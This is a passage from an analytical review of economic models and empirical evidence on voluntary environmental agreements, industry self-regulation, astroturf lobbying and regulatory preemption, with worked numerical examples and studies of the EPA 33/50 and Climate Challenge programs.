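Firms know more about their own plans than regulators do. Glachant therefore assumes the regulator knows only the range in which δ lies, with every value equally likely. The regulator must choose between a target that any firm would meet and a stricter one that an impatient firm would ignore.

Suppose λ is 0.2 and δ could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. Even the least patient firm would keep a promise of √(0.5 × 0.2), or 0.316, for a net benefit of 0.266. The law would require 0.2, for a net benefit of 0.18. If the regulator asks for 0.35 instead, the chance that the firm complies drops to 72 percent and the average net benefit to 0.208, so she does best by asking for 0.316.

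Uncertainty can also prevent worthwhile agreements. At λ = 0.6, the safe target is 0.548, below the 0.6 that the law would require, and a stricter target is too risky, so the regulator goes to the legislature. If she had known that the firm's δ was 0.7, she could have obtained a promise of 0.648.

She does gamble when the firm is probably impatient and legislators are very easy to lobby. With δ between 0.05 and 0.55 and λ = 0.05, the safe target is 0.05, the same as the law. She does better to ask for 0.095, which the firm will ignore about a quarter of the time, because the average net benefit is 0.067, compared with 0.049 from the law. Even a regulator who chooses her targets well should therefore expect some broken agreements.

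This calculation assigns no value to a broken promise, even though the law follows it. If the regulator also counted the later law, she would gamble more often, particularly if she were patient. *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* (Glachant, 2007) concludes that agreements can do better than legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither the firm nor the regulator discounts the future heavily. The abstract of the 2004 draft instead says that firms' impatience favors agreements where legislators are easily lobbied. Glachant's formula does not support this, since a more patient firm keeps a stricter promise at every λ.

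The draft also predicts that agreements should be common in heavy industry and energy, which make large, irreversible investments and lobby effectively, and it cites the many climate agreements in those sectors. This is weak evidence for the model, because those industries also emit a lot of carbon dioxide, which gave governments a reason to approach them first.

### Why an agreement is always possible here

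Maxwell and colleagues found that firms do nothing when consumers' organizing costs are high enough, and sometimes also when they are very low. In Glachant's model, the regulator and the firm can always find an agreement if agreements are enforceable. Glachant attributes the difference to the regulator, who can ask for a law without waiting for consumers to organize, so the firm always has something to lose. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, high organizing costs protect firms because nobody else will start a campaign. In the running example, an industry does nothing if its opponents' organizing cost is above 0.4. If a regulator could take the bill to the legislature at no cost, with the same 80 percent chance of success, that industry would accept any target up to 0.447.

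When organizing costs are low, the difference is that Glachant's regulator, unlike consumers, can call off the threat once she has an agreement. If the talks fail, the firm has done nothing yet that she can build on.

The result still holds when environmental groups can lobby. In an earlier version, *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003), a green lobby and the polluters compete to influence the legislature, and a welfare-improving agreement still always emerges. But the result does depend on the firm having to pay to influence the law, and on the legislator writing the bill. Glachant notes that if the regulator could write it, she would propose the best level, the legislator would pass it, and nobody would need an agreement. This assumes that the firm could not pay the legislator to reject her bill. Rejection would save the firm 0.5, and the legislator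 would want [λ/(1 − λ)] × 0.5 in return, so the firm would pay whenever λ was below one-half.

A bigger assumption is that the regulator wants what is best for society. If she does, any agreement she accepts must be at least as good as the law. Hansen (1997) drops this assumption and concludes that agreements could lower social welfare and even raise the cost of compliance. Glachant describes a later version in which the regulator is politically biased, the legislature wants what is best for society, and a deal becomes possible when the regulator's interests match the polluter's. Giving the legislature an effective veto reduces the risk of harmful agreements but does not remove it.

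Governments may also want agreements for other reasons. Blackman, Uribe and colleagues studied Colombia, a leading user of agreements with polluters, and found that the main motive was to build the capacity needed for wider regulatory reform. The agreements' additional effect on pollution was questionable.

The regulator also has to keep her side of the bargain, because a firm gains little from an agreement if the legislature passes the law anyway. *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements* argues that differences in regulators' ability to commit are a key reason countries use agreements so differently. The Netherlands had made more than 100 agreements, some replacing regulation and some supplementing it. Germany mostly used them to replace regulation and France to supplement it, while the United States had trouble making either kind work.

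### Volunteering first to weaken the regulator

In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, a firm can make an irreversible effort, r, before the regulator opens negotiations. If the talks fail, the regulator seeks a law requiring the best level of effort. The law's chance of passing, p, depends on how hard she works to gather evidence and make the case to legislators. Unlike in Glachant's model, both sides keep their agreements.

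The regulator works until a slightly higher chance of passage costs her as much as it is worth:

γ′(p) = U(q*) − U(r),

where γ(p) is the cost of her work, U is the net benefit to society and q* is the best level. Effort that the firm has already made reduces the right-hand side, because a law would then add less. She therefore works less, and the law becomes less likely.

The size of the effect depends on the cost of her work. Suppose that effort has the same costs and benefits as in Glachant's model, and that securing a law with probability p costs her p²/2. She then secures a 50 percent chance of a law if the firm has done nothing, but only a 21 percent chance if it has volunteered 0.355. The table shows the results with and without negotiations.

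| Situation | Effort volunteered first | Total effort agreed | Society's net benefit, after the regulator's costs | Firm's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No negotiations, firm does not volunteer | 0 | None | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| No negotiations, firm volunteers | 0.355 | None | 0.314 | 0.154 |
| Regulator has all the bargaining power, firm does not volunteer | 0 | 0.71 | 0.457 | 0.250 |
| Regulator has all the bargaining power, firm volunteers | 0.355 | 0.55 | 0.401 | 0.154 |
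| Firm has all the bargaining power | 0 | 0.13 | 0.125 | 0.009 |

If the regulator can only seek a law, the firm always volunteers something, and this voluntary effort helps both sides. The law is less likely to pass, but society keeps the 0.355 if it fails, and the regulator saves most of the cost of pursuing one.

If she can negotiate, the same voluntary effort lowers welfare. A tough negotiator could have got 0.71 from a firm that feared a 50% chance that the law would pass. Once the firm has volunteered, it has less to fear and will agree to no more than 0.55. An observer would see a firm that acted unasked and then agreed to do more, but the early action weakened the agreement. A firm with most of the bargaining power does not volunteer, because it can already get a lenient agreement.

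Fleckinger and Glachant ask whether governments should ban regulators from making such agreements. In the example, a ban would raise the net benefit from 0.125 to 0.314 if the firm had all the bargaining power, and lower it from 0.401 to 0.314 if the regulator did. The ban raises the net benefit if the regulator's share of the bargaining power is below about 0.4. A regulator would not impose the ban on herself, because once the firm has acted, an agreement is always at least as good for her as seeking a law.

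### How far these results hold

The case for a ban assumes that the firm will do nothing if talks fail. Lyon and Maxwell (2012), in *Self-Regulation, Negotiated Agreements and Social Welfare*, find that the option of an agreement lowers welfare only if the regulator has little bargaining power and the firm can commit to doing nothing after failed talks. In the example, a firm facing the law would rather volunteer 0.355, because that cuts its expected cost from 0.250 to 0.154. If it could still do so after talks failed, the regulator could count on a net benefit of 0.314 without an agreement. She would then refuse any target below 0.39, which rules out the lenient agreement of 0.13. I find their objection convincing, since a firm can usually still act after negotiations break down. They also find cases in which the firm regulates itself and no agreement follows, which does not happen in Fleckinger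 and Glachant's model.

The order of events also matters in other ways. Self-regulation raises welfare in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, where a subsidy program comes only after a tax has failed. Fleckinger and Glachant attribute the opposite results to the sequence of moves and the design of the agreement.

Lobbying by the firm does not change their conclusions. In this variant, both sides spend money to influence legislators, and the law's chance of passing equals the regulator's share of the total spending. With the same costs and benefits as before, that chance is (1 − r)/2. The firm volunteers r = 0.5, which halves the chance from 50 to 25 percent. A regulator with all the bargaining power then gets an agreement of 0.76, compared with 0.87 if the firm had not volunteered. Both targets are stricter than in the table because the agreement now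 also saves the firm the cost of lobbying.

The results change if the regulator's work affects how strict the law is rather than how likely it is to pass. Partial effort by the firm then has no influence on the law, and the firm can stop the regulator from seeking a law only by offering her as much as she would get from it. If she can negotiate, the firm waits to negotiate. If she cannot, it volunteers just enough to make a law not worth pursuing. In both cases, society is equally well off with or without self-regulation.

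In Fleckinger and Glachant's model of an industry with several firms, an agreement needs every firm's signature. When the regulator has all the bargaining power, one firm lags behind and the others volunteer the full amount that the agreement will require. The regulator can ask for no more than the laggard will accept, and the laggard, having done the least, would lose the least if the talks failed and no law passed. If the firms could coordinate, they would have one of them do nothing, which would weaken the agreement further. Regulators who negotiate should therefore prefer an industry that has not coordinated beforehand. Maxwell and colleagues advised the opposite, that antitrust authorities should let an industry agree on common limits, but the consumers in their model could not negotiate. Without negotiations, Fleckinger and Glachant also find that coordination makes both the firms and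 the regulator better off.

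## Why firms in one industry respond differently

In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, one firm lags while the others volunteer, even though the firms are identical. The running example cannot show this because it treats the industry as one actor. Splitting the industry into two identical firms changes the outcome at many organizing costs.

### When a rival's effort lets a firm do nothing

Suppose each of the two firms chooses its own effort v at a cost of v²/2. The industry's effort is the average of the two firms' efforts, so its total cost is the same as before if both firms make the same effort. Advocates still campaign unless the average is at least 0.5 − k/0.8. If the law passes, both firms must add the same amount to their existing effort, enough to raise the average to 0.5. Policymakers in Maxwell and colleagues' model also require the same addition from every firm.

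The table gives each firm's expected cost when the firms either volunteer an equal share of the effort that keeps advocates out or do nothing.

| What the two firms do | k = 0.05, where each firm's share is 0.4375 | k = 0.2, where each firm's share is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both volunteer | 0.096 each | 0.031 each |
| One volunteers, one does nothing | Volunteer 0.226, other firm 0.032 | Volunteer 0.163, other firm 0.056 |
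| Neither volunteers | 0.100 each | 0.100 each |

At k = 0.05, doing nothing costs a firm less whatever its rival does. If the rival has volunteered 0.4375, advocates still campaign, but the law requires each firm to add only 0.281 instead of 0.5. The other firm benefits from the milder law without having volunteered anything, while the rival must add the same 0.281 on top of its 0.4375, where each further unit costs more. Both firms foresee this, so neither volunteers, although both would be slightly better off if both did.

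At k = 0.2 the firms need to do less, and a firm that shirks raises its own expected cost from 0.031 to 0.056 because its share was needed to prevent a campaign. Economists call such a firm pivotal. But a firm that expects its rival to do nothing is better off doing nothing too, so two firms that distrust each other can still end up facing a law that both wanted to avoid.

More generally, Proposition 2 of Maxwell and colleagues shows that firms that choose separately can still preempt a law, but only at higher organizing costs than firms that choose together. In the example, two separate firms will each volunteer at most 0.309, which preempts the law only if the organizing cost k is at least 0.153. A coordinated industry volunteers whenever k is above 0.042.

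Competition in the product market gives a shirking firm a further advantage. In the earlier example of two firms facing a price of 10 − Q, each earned a profit of 9 at a unit cost of 1. If one firm alone adopts controls that raise its unit cost to 2.5, its profit falls to 4 and its rival's rises to 12.25. Because the law would add the same controls to both, the rival would keep its lead after the law passed.

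Research on established firms that try to keep a newcomer out of a market finds the opposite problem. These firms may together produce too much, because each firm also sells the extra output it uses as a deterrent. Maxwell and colleagues point out that voluntary effort brings a firm no such private benefit.

Identical firms need not share the effort equally. If k is 0.25, the average must be 0.1875, and one firm would supply the whole amount, with an effort of 0.375, rather than risk the law. Its rival would then do nothing. Every division between that one and an equal split is also stable. Maxwell and colleagues acknowledge this continuum of unequal outcomes but analyze only the equal ones, for simplicity. When one firm cleans up and the other does nothing, they differ only in what each expects the other to do, though an observer might think they had different values or costs.

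### Why more firms need not mean less effort

Free-riding gets worse as an industry gains members. In the example, the lowest organizing cost at which firms volunteer rises from 0.153 to 0.202 with ten separate firms, and approaches 0.211 with a very large number. This threshold stays well below 0.4, where advocates would not campaign anyway, because each firm remains pivotal in principle.

In practice, a firm in a large industry would have trouble believing that it was pivotal. With 100 firms, one firm's whole contribution changes the advocates' expected gain by about 0.002. The firm's effort matters only if the others have stopped almost exactly at the level that keeps advocates out. To do that, they would have to know the organizing cost k, which is about 0.21, to within 1 percent, and that is unrealistic.

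Maxwell and colleagues nevertheless argue that the number of firms has no clear overall effect. Free-riding reduces the supply of voluntary effort, but the amount firms need to supply also depends on how strict a rule consumers would win. Having more firms can make that rule either stricter or milder. When there is more competition, firms pass more of a cost increase on to buyers. In the example with a price of 10 − Q, two firms pass on two-thirds of it and ten firms pass on about 91 percent, which makes consumers warier of a strict rule. But ten firms may also pollute more in total, so each increase in strictness removes more pollution and is worth more to consumers.

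A crowded industry may volunteer when a concentrated one does not, if the rule it faces would be milder. With k = 0.15, two firms facing a law that requires 0.5 do nothing, while ten firms facing a law that requires 0.35 each volunteer 0.1625. Maxwell and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Seema Arora and Tim Cason, who found that companies in less concentrated industries were more likely to join a voluntary program to cut toxic releases. They take this as a sign that differences in the amount required outweigh free-riding. The inference is loose, since companies also join such programs for publicity and technical help.

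### Letting competitors agree

Coordination solves the problem in the table. At k = 0.1, a coordinated industry volunteers 0.375 and nobody campaigns. Two firms acting separately volunteer nothing, and the advocates get 0.4 on average from a campaign that costs them 0.1. Society's net benefit is 0.234 with coordination and 0.1 without it. Maxwell and colleagues therefore think antitrust authorities should let competitors agree on pollution limits. As far as they know, American antitrust law does not forbid such agreements, though it does forbid agreements to restrict sales or raise prices. They also cite a survey in which some companies responded more positively to pollution programs sponsored by their own trade association.

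Their argument assumes that no firm would go further than the group. But competitors can also use an agreement to limit what each of them does. In 1953 the Detroit carmakers signed an agreement to research car pollution and its control together. In 1969 the Justice Department sued them and their trade association, alleging a conspiracy to hold back the technology. The carmakers replied that they had cooperated to speed it up. The Pop History Dig, a history website, notes that few advances in pollution control reached new cars in those sixteen years.

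Slow progress alone does not show who was right, because a carmaker working alone would also have had little reason to add expensive equipment that customers had not asked for. But the case does show a risk that Proposition 2 leaves out. If one carmaker could have gained an advantage by developing the technology first, the others had a reason to agree that nobody would. An authority can reduce that risk by letting competitors set a common minimum while forbidding any promise not to exceed it.

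### When one firm's effort is enough

In Suijs and Wielhouwer's model of financial disclosure, two identical firms compete for an investor's money, and they sometimes need to make unequal efforts to deter a law.

Each firm decides in advance how accurate its report will be, from 0.5 (no better than a coin toss) to 1 (always right). Suppose each firm has a 40 percent chance of success, and returns 3 for every 1 invested if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A safe alternative returns 1. With no information, the investor still invests in the firms, since they return 1.2 on average. With full information about both firms, the investor would get 2.28 on average. A rule requiring full disclosure is therefore worth 1.08 per unit invested, and a regulator who acts for investors will impose it if it costs less than that.

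Suppose the rule costs 0.5. If one firm issues a report that is 90 percent accurate and the other reports nothing useful, the investor gets 1.78. The rule would add only 0.5, which is what it costs, so the regulator does not impose it. One firm's report is enough because the investor can choose that firm when the report is good and its rival when the report is bad.

The firms cannot share the work of deterring the rule equally. If both issued reports that were 90 percent accurate, either could stop without triggering the rule, and would gain by stopping. If only one firm reports, it attracts the money about 42 percent of the time and its silent rival 58 percent. Both do better than under the rule, where the money goes to the safe alternative if both reports are bad and each firm gets it only 32 percent of the time on average. So each firm wants the other to deter the rule, which causes the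 coordination problem mentioned earlier.

The pattern changes with other numbers. At a cost of 1, the firms could deter the rule with equal reports that were 56 percent accurate, provided their managers disliked risk enough to value getting half of the money for certain. Below a cost of 0.36, they could not deter it at all. If the investments are more likely to succeed than to fail, the firm that reports more is the one that gains. That firm then discloses everything, which is more than it needs to, and this is why investors can prefer this outcome to the rule.

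Suijs and Wielhouwer conclude that a regulator need not insist that every firm take part, and suggest that an agreement with a few large firms can sometimes serve investors just as well. They describe a Dutch attempt to get property funds to set their own disclosure standards. The regulator required 75 percent of the funds to take part. Some funds were more willing than others, and after five years they had reached no satisfactory agreement.

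That advice suits disclosure better than pollution or safety. A good report from one fund helps an investor decide where to invest, but a clean factory doesn't reduce the smoke from the factory next door. The experiments on voluntary programs, where nearly all companies had to take part, support this. A few leading firms can probably stand in for the rest only where their effort benefits people who deal with the whole industry.

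### Firms that want the law

In the models so far, every firm would rather avoid the law because the firms are identical and the law costs them all the same. Firms that differ can respond differently, as in the case of DuPont, which was ahead of its competitors in substitutes for CFCs.

A firm can gain from a law that raises its own costs if the law raises its rivals' costs by enough. In the example where two firms face a price of 10 − Q and each earn 9, suppose a law would raise the first firm's unit cost from 1 to 1.5 and its rival's from 1 to 3. The first firm would sell more at a higher price and earn 11.1, while its rival's profit would fall to 3.4. In this example, the first firm gains whenever the law raises its rival's unit cost by more than twice as much as its own. With ten firms, it gains if the average increase in its rivals' unit costs is more than about 11 percent larger than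 its own increase.

A firm in that position is a poor partner for preemption. In the running example, if a firm that wanted the law paid 0.02 of the advocates' organizing cost of 0.05, the advocates would campaign even if the industry had volunteered 0.4375, just as they would with a government subsidy of the same size. If the firm's rivals expected this, they would have even less reason to volunteer.

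The low-cost firm may then clean up early and call for a law, while its rival fights the law and waits. But cleaning up early is expensive if the law never passes. On the same numbers, a firm that raises its unit cost to 1.5 while its rival stays at 1 earns only 7.1. If the law had a 20 percent chance of passing anyway, cleaning up early would pay only if it raised that chance to at least 58 percent. A firm that wants a law therefore usually does better to lobby for it first and change its conduct later, unless changing early shows legislators that the law is practical, as DuPont's pledge may have done.

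The rival would probably spend more to stop the law than the first firm would to pass it, because the rival would lose 5.6 and the first firm would gain 2.1. A trade association that represents both has reason to oppose the law, because together they would lose 3.5. The association's position is therefore weak evidence of what each member wants, and the same caution applies when AI developers disagree in public about a bill.

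### What effort reveals about costs

A firm that shows legislators a law is practical also reveals that it could afford a stricter one. The earlier models leave out this effect because they assume everyone knows what effort costs.

Suppose the regulator believes that effort z costs the industry z², when it actually costs half that. With k = 0.2 and a 0.8 chance of passage, the industry can volunteer effort of 0.25 at a true cost of 0.031, and nobody campaigns. Doing nothing would cost it 0.100 on average, so volunteering looks better. But the regulator may find out what the effort cost, perhaps by inspecting the new equipment. It would then conclude that the best law for society requires effort of 1 instead of 0.5. Advocates would have much more to gain from a campaign, and the industry's expected cost would rise to 0.406.

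If the industry cannot respond in time, it should volunteer only if the chance of revealing its true cost is below about 18 percent. If it can respond, it could still keep advocates out by raising its effort to 0.75, for a total cost of 0.281, almost three times the expected cost of doing nothing in the first place. Voluntary effort can therefore preempt a law or lead to a tougher one, depending on what the regulator learns from it. Maxwell's warning about strict enforcement concerns the same danger for a single firm.

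A firm with low compliance costs therefore has to consider whether its rivals have low costs too. If the whole industry can comply cheaply, each firm loses from a stricter law and has reason to hide how cheap compliance is. If only one firm can, that firm may profit from the law and has reason to advertise its low costs. So two firms with the same low costs but in different industries could make opposite choices about whether to volunteer.

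Voluntary effort is also a signal to citizens, activists and politicians, according to a 2019 article for Stanford's Graduate School of Business by a coauthor of the experiments on voluntary programs. Voters may take the effort as a sign that the industry has the problem in hand, while a regulator may conclude that the industry could do more. Firms that worry mainly about public opinion should therefore volunteer more readily and more visibly than firms that deal mainly with an expert agency.

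### Lobbying through someone else

A firm can also adopt voluntary measures in public while resisting regulation through other people. Lloyd Bentsen, a senator from Texas, coined the term "astroturf" for campaigns that public relations firms manufacture to look like grassroots movements. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Astroturf*, model why a firm would pay for such a campaign.

A decision-maker wants to match the strictness of a rule to the harm a firm's project would do, but she does not know how large the harm is. She has no reason to believe what the firm tells her, because it wants a mild rule whether the harm is large or small. An interest group knows the size of the harm, and she can learn it from the group if lobbying costs the group enough that it lobbies only when its claim about the harm is true.

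Suppose the right rule is 0.2 if the harm is low and 0.8 if it is high, and both are equally likely. An industry-friendly group wants a rule 0.4 below the right one, and its loss is the square of the distance between the rule it gets and the rule it wants. If the harm is low, getting a rule of 0.2 instead of 0.8 is worth 0.84 to the group. If the harm is high, the same difference is worth only 0.12, because 0.2 is then weaker than even this group wants. If lobbying costs 0.3, the group lobbies only when the harm is low. The decision-maker can therefore infer the harm from whether the group lobbies, and she sets 0.2 if it does and 0.8 if it does not.

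The firm can spoil this by secretly paying 0.2 of the group's cost. Lobbying now costs the group 0.1, less than the 0.12 it gains, so it lobbies even when the harm is high. If the decision-maker suspects nothing, she sets a rule of 0.2 where 0.8 was needed. If she is suspicious enough to ignore the group, she always sets 0.5. The firm can still benefit from this. If a rule of p costs it p², a steady 0.5 costs 0.25, while an even chance of 0.2 or 0.8 costs 0.34 on average.

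Lyon and Maxwell give the example of People for the West!, which described itself as a grassroots campaign for western communities. In 1992 it got 96 percent of its funding from corporate sponsors, including Chevron and several mining companies. The sponsors wanted to keep an 1872 law that let them buy public land for mining at $5 an acre. In another case, a public relations firm funded by the drug industry's trade association collected signatures on the letterhead of a Michigan nonprofit, the Consumer Alliance, which opposed laws to lower drug prices for poor patients.

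A firm can also openly subsidize its opponents, a strategy Lyon and Maxwell call the bear hug. After the Brent Spar protests, Shell gave environmental groups space in its educational and other materials to explain their views. Such support also makes lobbying less informative, because what a group says no longer depends only on what it knows and what it is willing to spend.

Self-regulation is another of these strategies. If a firm voluntarily does enough that an interest group no longer finds lobbying worthwhile, the decision-maker does not hear from the group and may never learn how serious the harm is. In the running example, campaigns used up money and produced nothing of value to society, so society saved money when advocates did not campaign. In this model, campaigns also produce information, and all three strategies leave the decision-maker worse off. Preemption is therefore most attractive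 where people already understand the harm, and more doubtful where only specialists do.

Senator Carl Levin proposed making companies disclose what they spend on astroturf lobbying, but Congress passed the bill without that requirement. Lyon and Maxwell conclude that disclosure would help decision-makers only to a degree, because a firm that could no longer hide its payments could turn to a bear hug or to self-regulation.

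## Tests of the claim that threats produce voluntary effort

Researchers can rarely observe what a campaign would cost an advocacy group or how likely a law is to pass, so to test whether threats produce voluntary effort, they need a measurable proxy for the threat. Several have studied American environmental politics, because manufacturers in the United States must report their toxic releases and environmental groups are much stronger in some states than in others.

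The evidence somewhat supports the predictions that firms volunteer more as their opponents get stronger and that voluntary effort reduces demand for a law. There is very little evidence on the point at which firms stop volunteering.

### Whether strong environmental groups bring more effort

Maxwell and colleagues tested their own model on state data for 17 toxic chemicals, covering 1988 to 1992. Their measure of threat was membership in environmental groups, since a group with many members can start a campaign more cheaply. One more member per thousand residents went with 31.1 fewer pounds of releases, weighted by toxicity, for every thousand dollars of goods shipped, calculated at the sample average. (The 1998 working paper used a different design.)

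This is the direction the model predicts, but the evidence is thin. There are only 50 states, and the study's measures of state politics had no significant effect. Organized citizens may matter more than state politics, as the model implies, or the sample may have been too small to detect anything but a large effect. Membership may also be higher where residents are richer or industry is cleaner for other reasons.

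Data on individual firms avoid some of these problems. In 1991 the EPA started the 33/50 program, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. The EPA could not enforce the targets. It eventually invited more than 10,000 companies, and 1,294 joined. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, compared 165 manufacturers that joined with 160 that did not. They found that firms were more likely to join if their plants were in states with more Sierra Club members per resident, and interpreted this as support for preemption.

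Recent enforcement actions also strongly predicted joining. Of the firms that joined, 42 percent had faced an action under the Clean Air Act in 1989 or 1990, compared with 10 percent of those that did not. Joiners were also much larger, averaging about 34,000 employees against 5,000. After controlling for size and other differences, Innes and Sam estimate that a recent enforcement action raised the likelihood of joining by 12 percentage points.

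Joining seems to have led to lighter enforcement, although Maxwell had warned that firms that act early may attract stricter enforcement. The EPA said that participants would get no relief from normal enforcement, but by 1995 their plants were receiving between 26 and 37 percent fewer inspections than they otherwise would have, depending on the statistical model, and were 44 percent less likely to face an enforcement action.

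A firm that joins a voluntary program to get fewer inspections under existing laws is not preempting a new one. The two motives are hard to separate, because Innes and Sam also found that plants in states with more Sierra Club members faced somewhat more enforcement actions, though fewer inspections. Local members may report violations or press officials to act. Sierra Club membership therefore reflects pressure under current law as well as the prospect of a new law, which also weakens the state study.

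Innes and Sam also tested other motives. Firms in industries facing activist boycotts were somewhat more likely to join, but this result was significant in only one of their two fuller models. Selling directly to consumers made no difference, so they found no sign that firms joined to attract environmentally minded customers. Earlier studies had found such an effect but did not account for boycotts or preemption.

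*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) examined the Climate Challenge program, in which electric utilities promised the Department of Energy to limit their greenhouse gas emissions between 1995 and 2000. It found no effect of Sierra Club membership. The threat of regulation was explicit, since the Clinton administration was considering tradable emission limits and the department said on its website that an effective voluntary effort might "negate the need for legislation or regulation".

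Of the 132 large utilities in the study, 62 joined when the program launched in March 1995, 21 joined later and 49 never joined. Early joiners tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental bills. I calculate from the study's coefficients that a 22-point difference on a 100-point scale of those votes, a typical gap between utilities, raised the odds of joining early rather than never by about 40 percent. Early joiners also spent more on dealings with regulatory agencies.

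Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that Sierra Club membership did not matter because utilities cared more about avoiding a law than about pleasing environmental groups. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, however, firms please such groups in order to avoid a law. The result fits Baron's model better, because in that model firms need to satisfy the legislators whose votes decide the outcome. But any federal law would have applied to utilities in every state, including those whose representatives opposed it. The early joiners may have been trying to influence their own representatives, or state rules that could follow.

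### Whether firms that join do more

Joining the 33/50 program did not guarantee that a company reduced its pollution. Releases of the program's chemicals fell 42 percent between 1991 and 1994, compared with 22 percent for other reported chemicals. EPA figures for 1990 to 1996 show reductions of 59 percent among participants and 43 percent among companies that reported the same chemicals but did not join. Two of the chemicals damage the ozone layer, and an international treaty was already phasing them out, so not all of the reduction was voluntary.

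Companies that joined might have cut their releases anyway. After correcting for this, Innes and Sam estimate that participation reduced releases by more than 45 percent of the participants' average 1990 level. They attribute 70 to 85 percent of the reduction to 1992, the first full year of the program. This speed makes me suspect that some firms signed up for cuts they were already planning, and the correction may not fully account for this. But participants had cut their releases by only 18.5 percent between 1988 and 1990, compared with 35.5 percent for non-participants, so they were not simply claiming credit for work already done.

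Other estimates of the effect are much smaller. Khanna and Damon (1999) put it at less than 19 percent, and Vidovic and Khanna (2007) argued that it disappears after allowing for changes over time that affected all firms. Innes and Sam also allowed for such changes but studied a broader range of manufacturers. The size of the program's effect therefore remains in dispute, as does whether joining is a good measure of voluntary effort.

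Delmas and Montes-Sancho found that utilities in the Climate Challenge program did not, as a group, emit significantly less carbon dioxide per unit of electricity than utilities that stayed out. Early joiners emitted significantly less than nonparticipants, but late joiners did not. Late joiners had also previously invested less in pollution controls than early joiners or nonparticipants. Participants faced no penalty for missing their own targets and could leave the program at will.

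In Delmas and Montes-Sancho's illustration, a utility that emitted 0.69 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour in 1996 would emit 0.204 tons in 2000 if it joined early. They describe this as a relative decrease of 14.1 percent, but it is a cut of about 70 percent in four years, which is implausible for a company that burns mostly fossil fuels. Their regression also explains the level of each utility's emissions, not the change from its own starting point, and some early joiners may have been cleaner to begin with.

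The late joiners resemble the firms in Glachant's model that sign an agreement without meaning to comply. But the firms in the model sign to delay a law, and the late joiners faced no more political pressure than the utilities that never joined. They more likely joined to protect their reputations. Nine months after the launch, a nonprofit group put Virginia Power on a list of the nation's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. For a company in that position, signing was an easy way to avoid criticism.

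### Whether voluntary effort reduces demand for a law

Firms can preempt a law only if their effort changes what other people want. Researchers can test this directly by describing different voluntary efforts to different survey respondents and comparing their answers. *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz 2018) gives survey questions about six environmental issues. Respondents first said whether they wanted a particular law. They then said whether they would still want it if all the companies in the industry took a voluntary step, and if only half did. Some respondents read about a small step and others about a larger one.

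| Issue | Law in question | Smaller voluntary step | Larger voluntary step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluefin tuna | Ban on sales | No fishing in 20 percent of tuna waters | No fishing in 40 percent |
| New cars | At least 60 miles per gallon by 2020 | At least 40 miles per gallon | At least 50 miles per gallon |
| Genetically modified food | Ban | Labels from 2020 | Labels from 2014 |
| Neonicotinoid insecticides | Ban | Safety training for farmers | Training, and no sales to growers of crops that attract bees |
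| Plastic food containers | Ban | 30 percent recycled content | 70 percent recycled content |
| Wind turbines | Ban where birds are at risk | 25 percent fewer bird deaths | 60 percent fewer bird deaths |

The activists in the study included 2,374 dues-paying members of the National Audubon Society, donors to it, or subscribers to its political alerts. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz found others by cosponsoring an online petition on climate change and later emailing the 10,710 people who had signed it. Only 16 percent responded, so these answers come from the more engaged signers. The study also covered the general public and two samples of government officials.

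According to *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, some of the steps that made all three groups less likely to want a law were very modest. For example, federal rules already required new passenger cars to average 44 to 45 miles per gallon by 2020. The smaller voluntary step in the table set a minimum of 40 for every car, which is more demanding than an average of 40 but still far from the proposed 60.

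The running example would not predict this result. Supporting a law in a survey takes no money or effort, so its advocates should want the law as long as it requires more than the industry has already done. Maxwell and colleagues' fuller model fits the result better, because consumers in that model want less additional control once they have some. Respondents may also have weighed the smaller remaining benefit against drawbacks mentioned in the survey questions, such as lost jobs or more expensive food.

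The experiments show a change in opinion, not in political action. An activist who says in a survey that a law is no longer necessary might still sign a petition for it when a friend asks. Respondents also had to take the companies' promises as given, but in practice an opponent would point out that a promise is unenforceable or that the companies are breaking it. A real pledge would therefore probably have a smaller effect.

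The result that voluntary programs work only when nearly all companies join comes from a 2017 working paper version of *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*. The published article says that the effects were strongest when all companies joined. The experiments compared participation by all companies with participation by half, so they give no estimate for levels in between, such as four out of five, and cannot show how many companies can stay out before a program stops working.

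Two studies by Dana and Nadler, in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, suggest that companies' announcements of voluntary action can also increase public support for a law. The studies covered practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, where company action could either convince the public that companies had the problem in hand or draw attention to a problem that needed a law.

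This may be because Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require the practice companies had adopted, while Malhotra, Monin and Tomz asked about laws that went much further. A company that sells only cage-free eggs shows that a cage-free law is practical, but a carmaker that reaches 40 miles per gallon does not show that 60 is possible. If that is right, voluntary effort is better at preventing a strict law than at preventing one that would make everyone match the leaders.

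### Whether a strong enough threat ends voluntary effort

None of these results shows firms giving up voluntary effort because their opponents have become too strong. But a study that fits a straight line to threat and effort would probably miss this even if it happened. In the running example, effort stops only at the very lowest organizing costs, so a line fitted to cases across the whole range would still show effort rising with threat.

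Innes and Sam let the effect of Sierra Club membership on joining the 33/50 program vary with the level of membership. In their estimates, the effect shrinks as membership grows, and their coefficients imply that it eventually reverses. On average, firms in the study operated in states with about 2.4 members per thousand residents. By my calculation, a firm with average releases is most likely to join at about 3.7 members per thousand in one version of their model and about 3.0 in another. For heavier polluters, the likelihood peaks at a lower membership level, about 2.4 for a firm that released as much as the average participant.

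That is roughly the pattern Maxwell and colleagues predict. An earlier peak for heavy polluters would also make sense if they expected to lose the most from cooperating. But a curve of this kind always turns somewhere, and relatively few firms lie far beyond the peak, so the downward part is uncertain. Firms in the greenest states might also have had less reason to join because state rules already covered them. The estimates for releases show less sign of a reversal. At the average, higher membership was associated with lower releases, and the term that would reverse the trend was not statistically significant.

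The curve might explain why Delmas and Montes-Sancho found no effect of Sierra Club membership. They fitted only a straight line, which can come out flat when a rise is followed by a fall. Their data could be used to check this.

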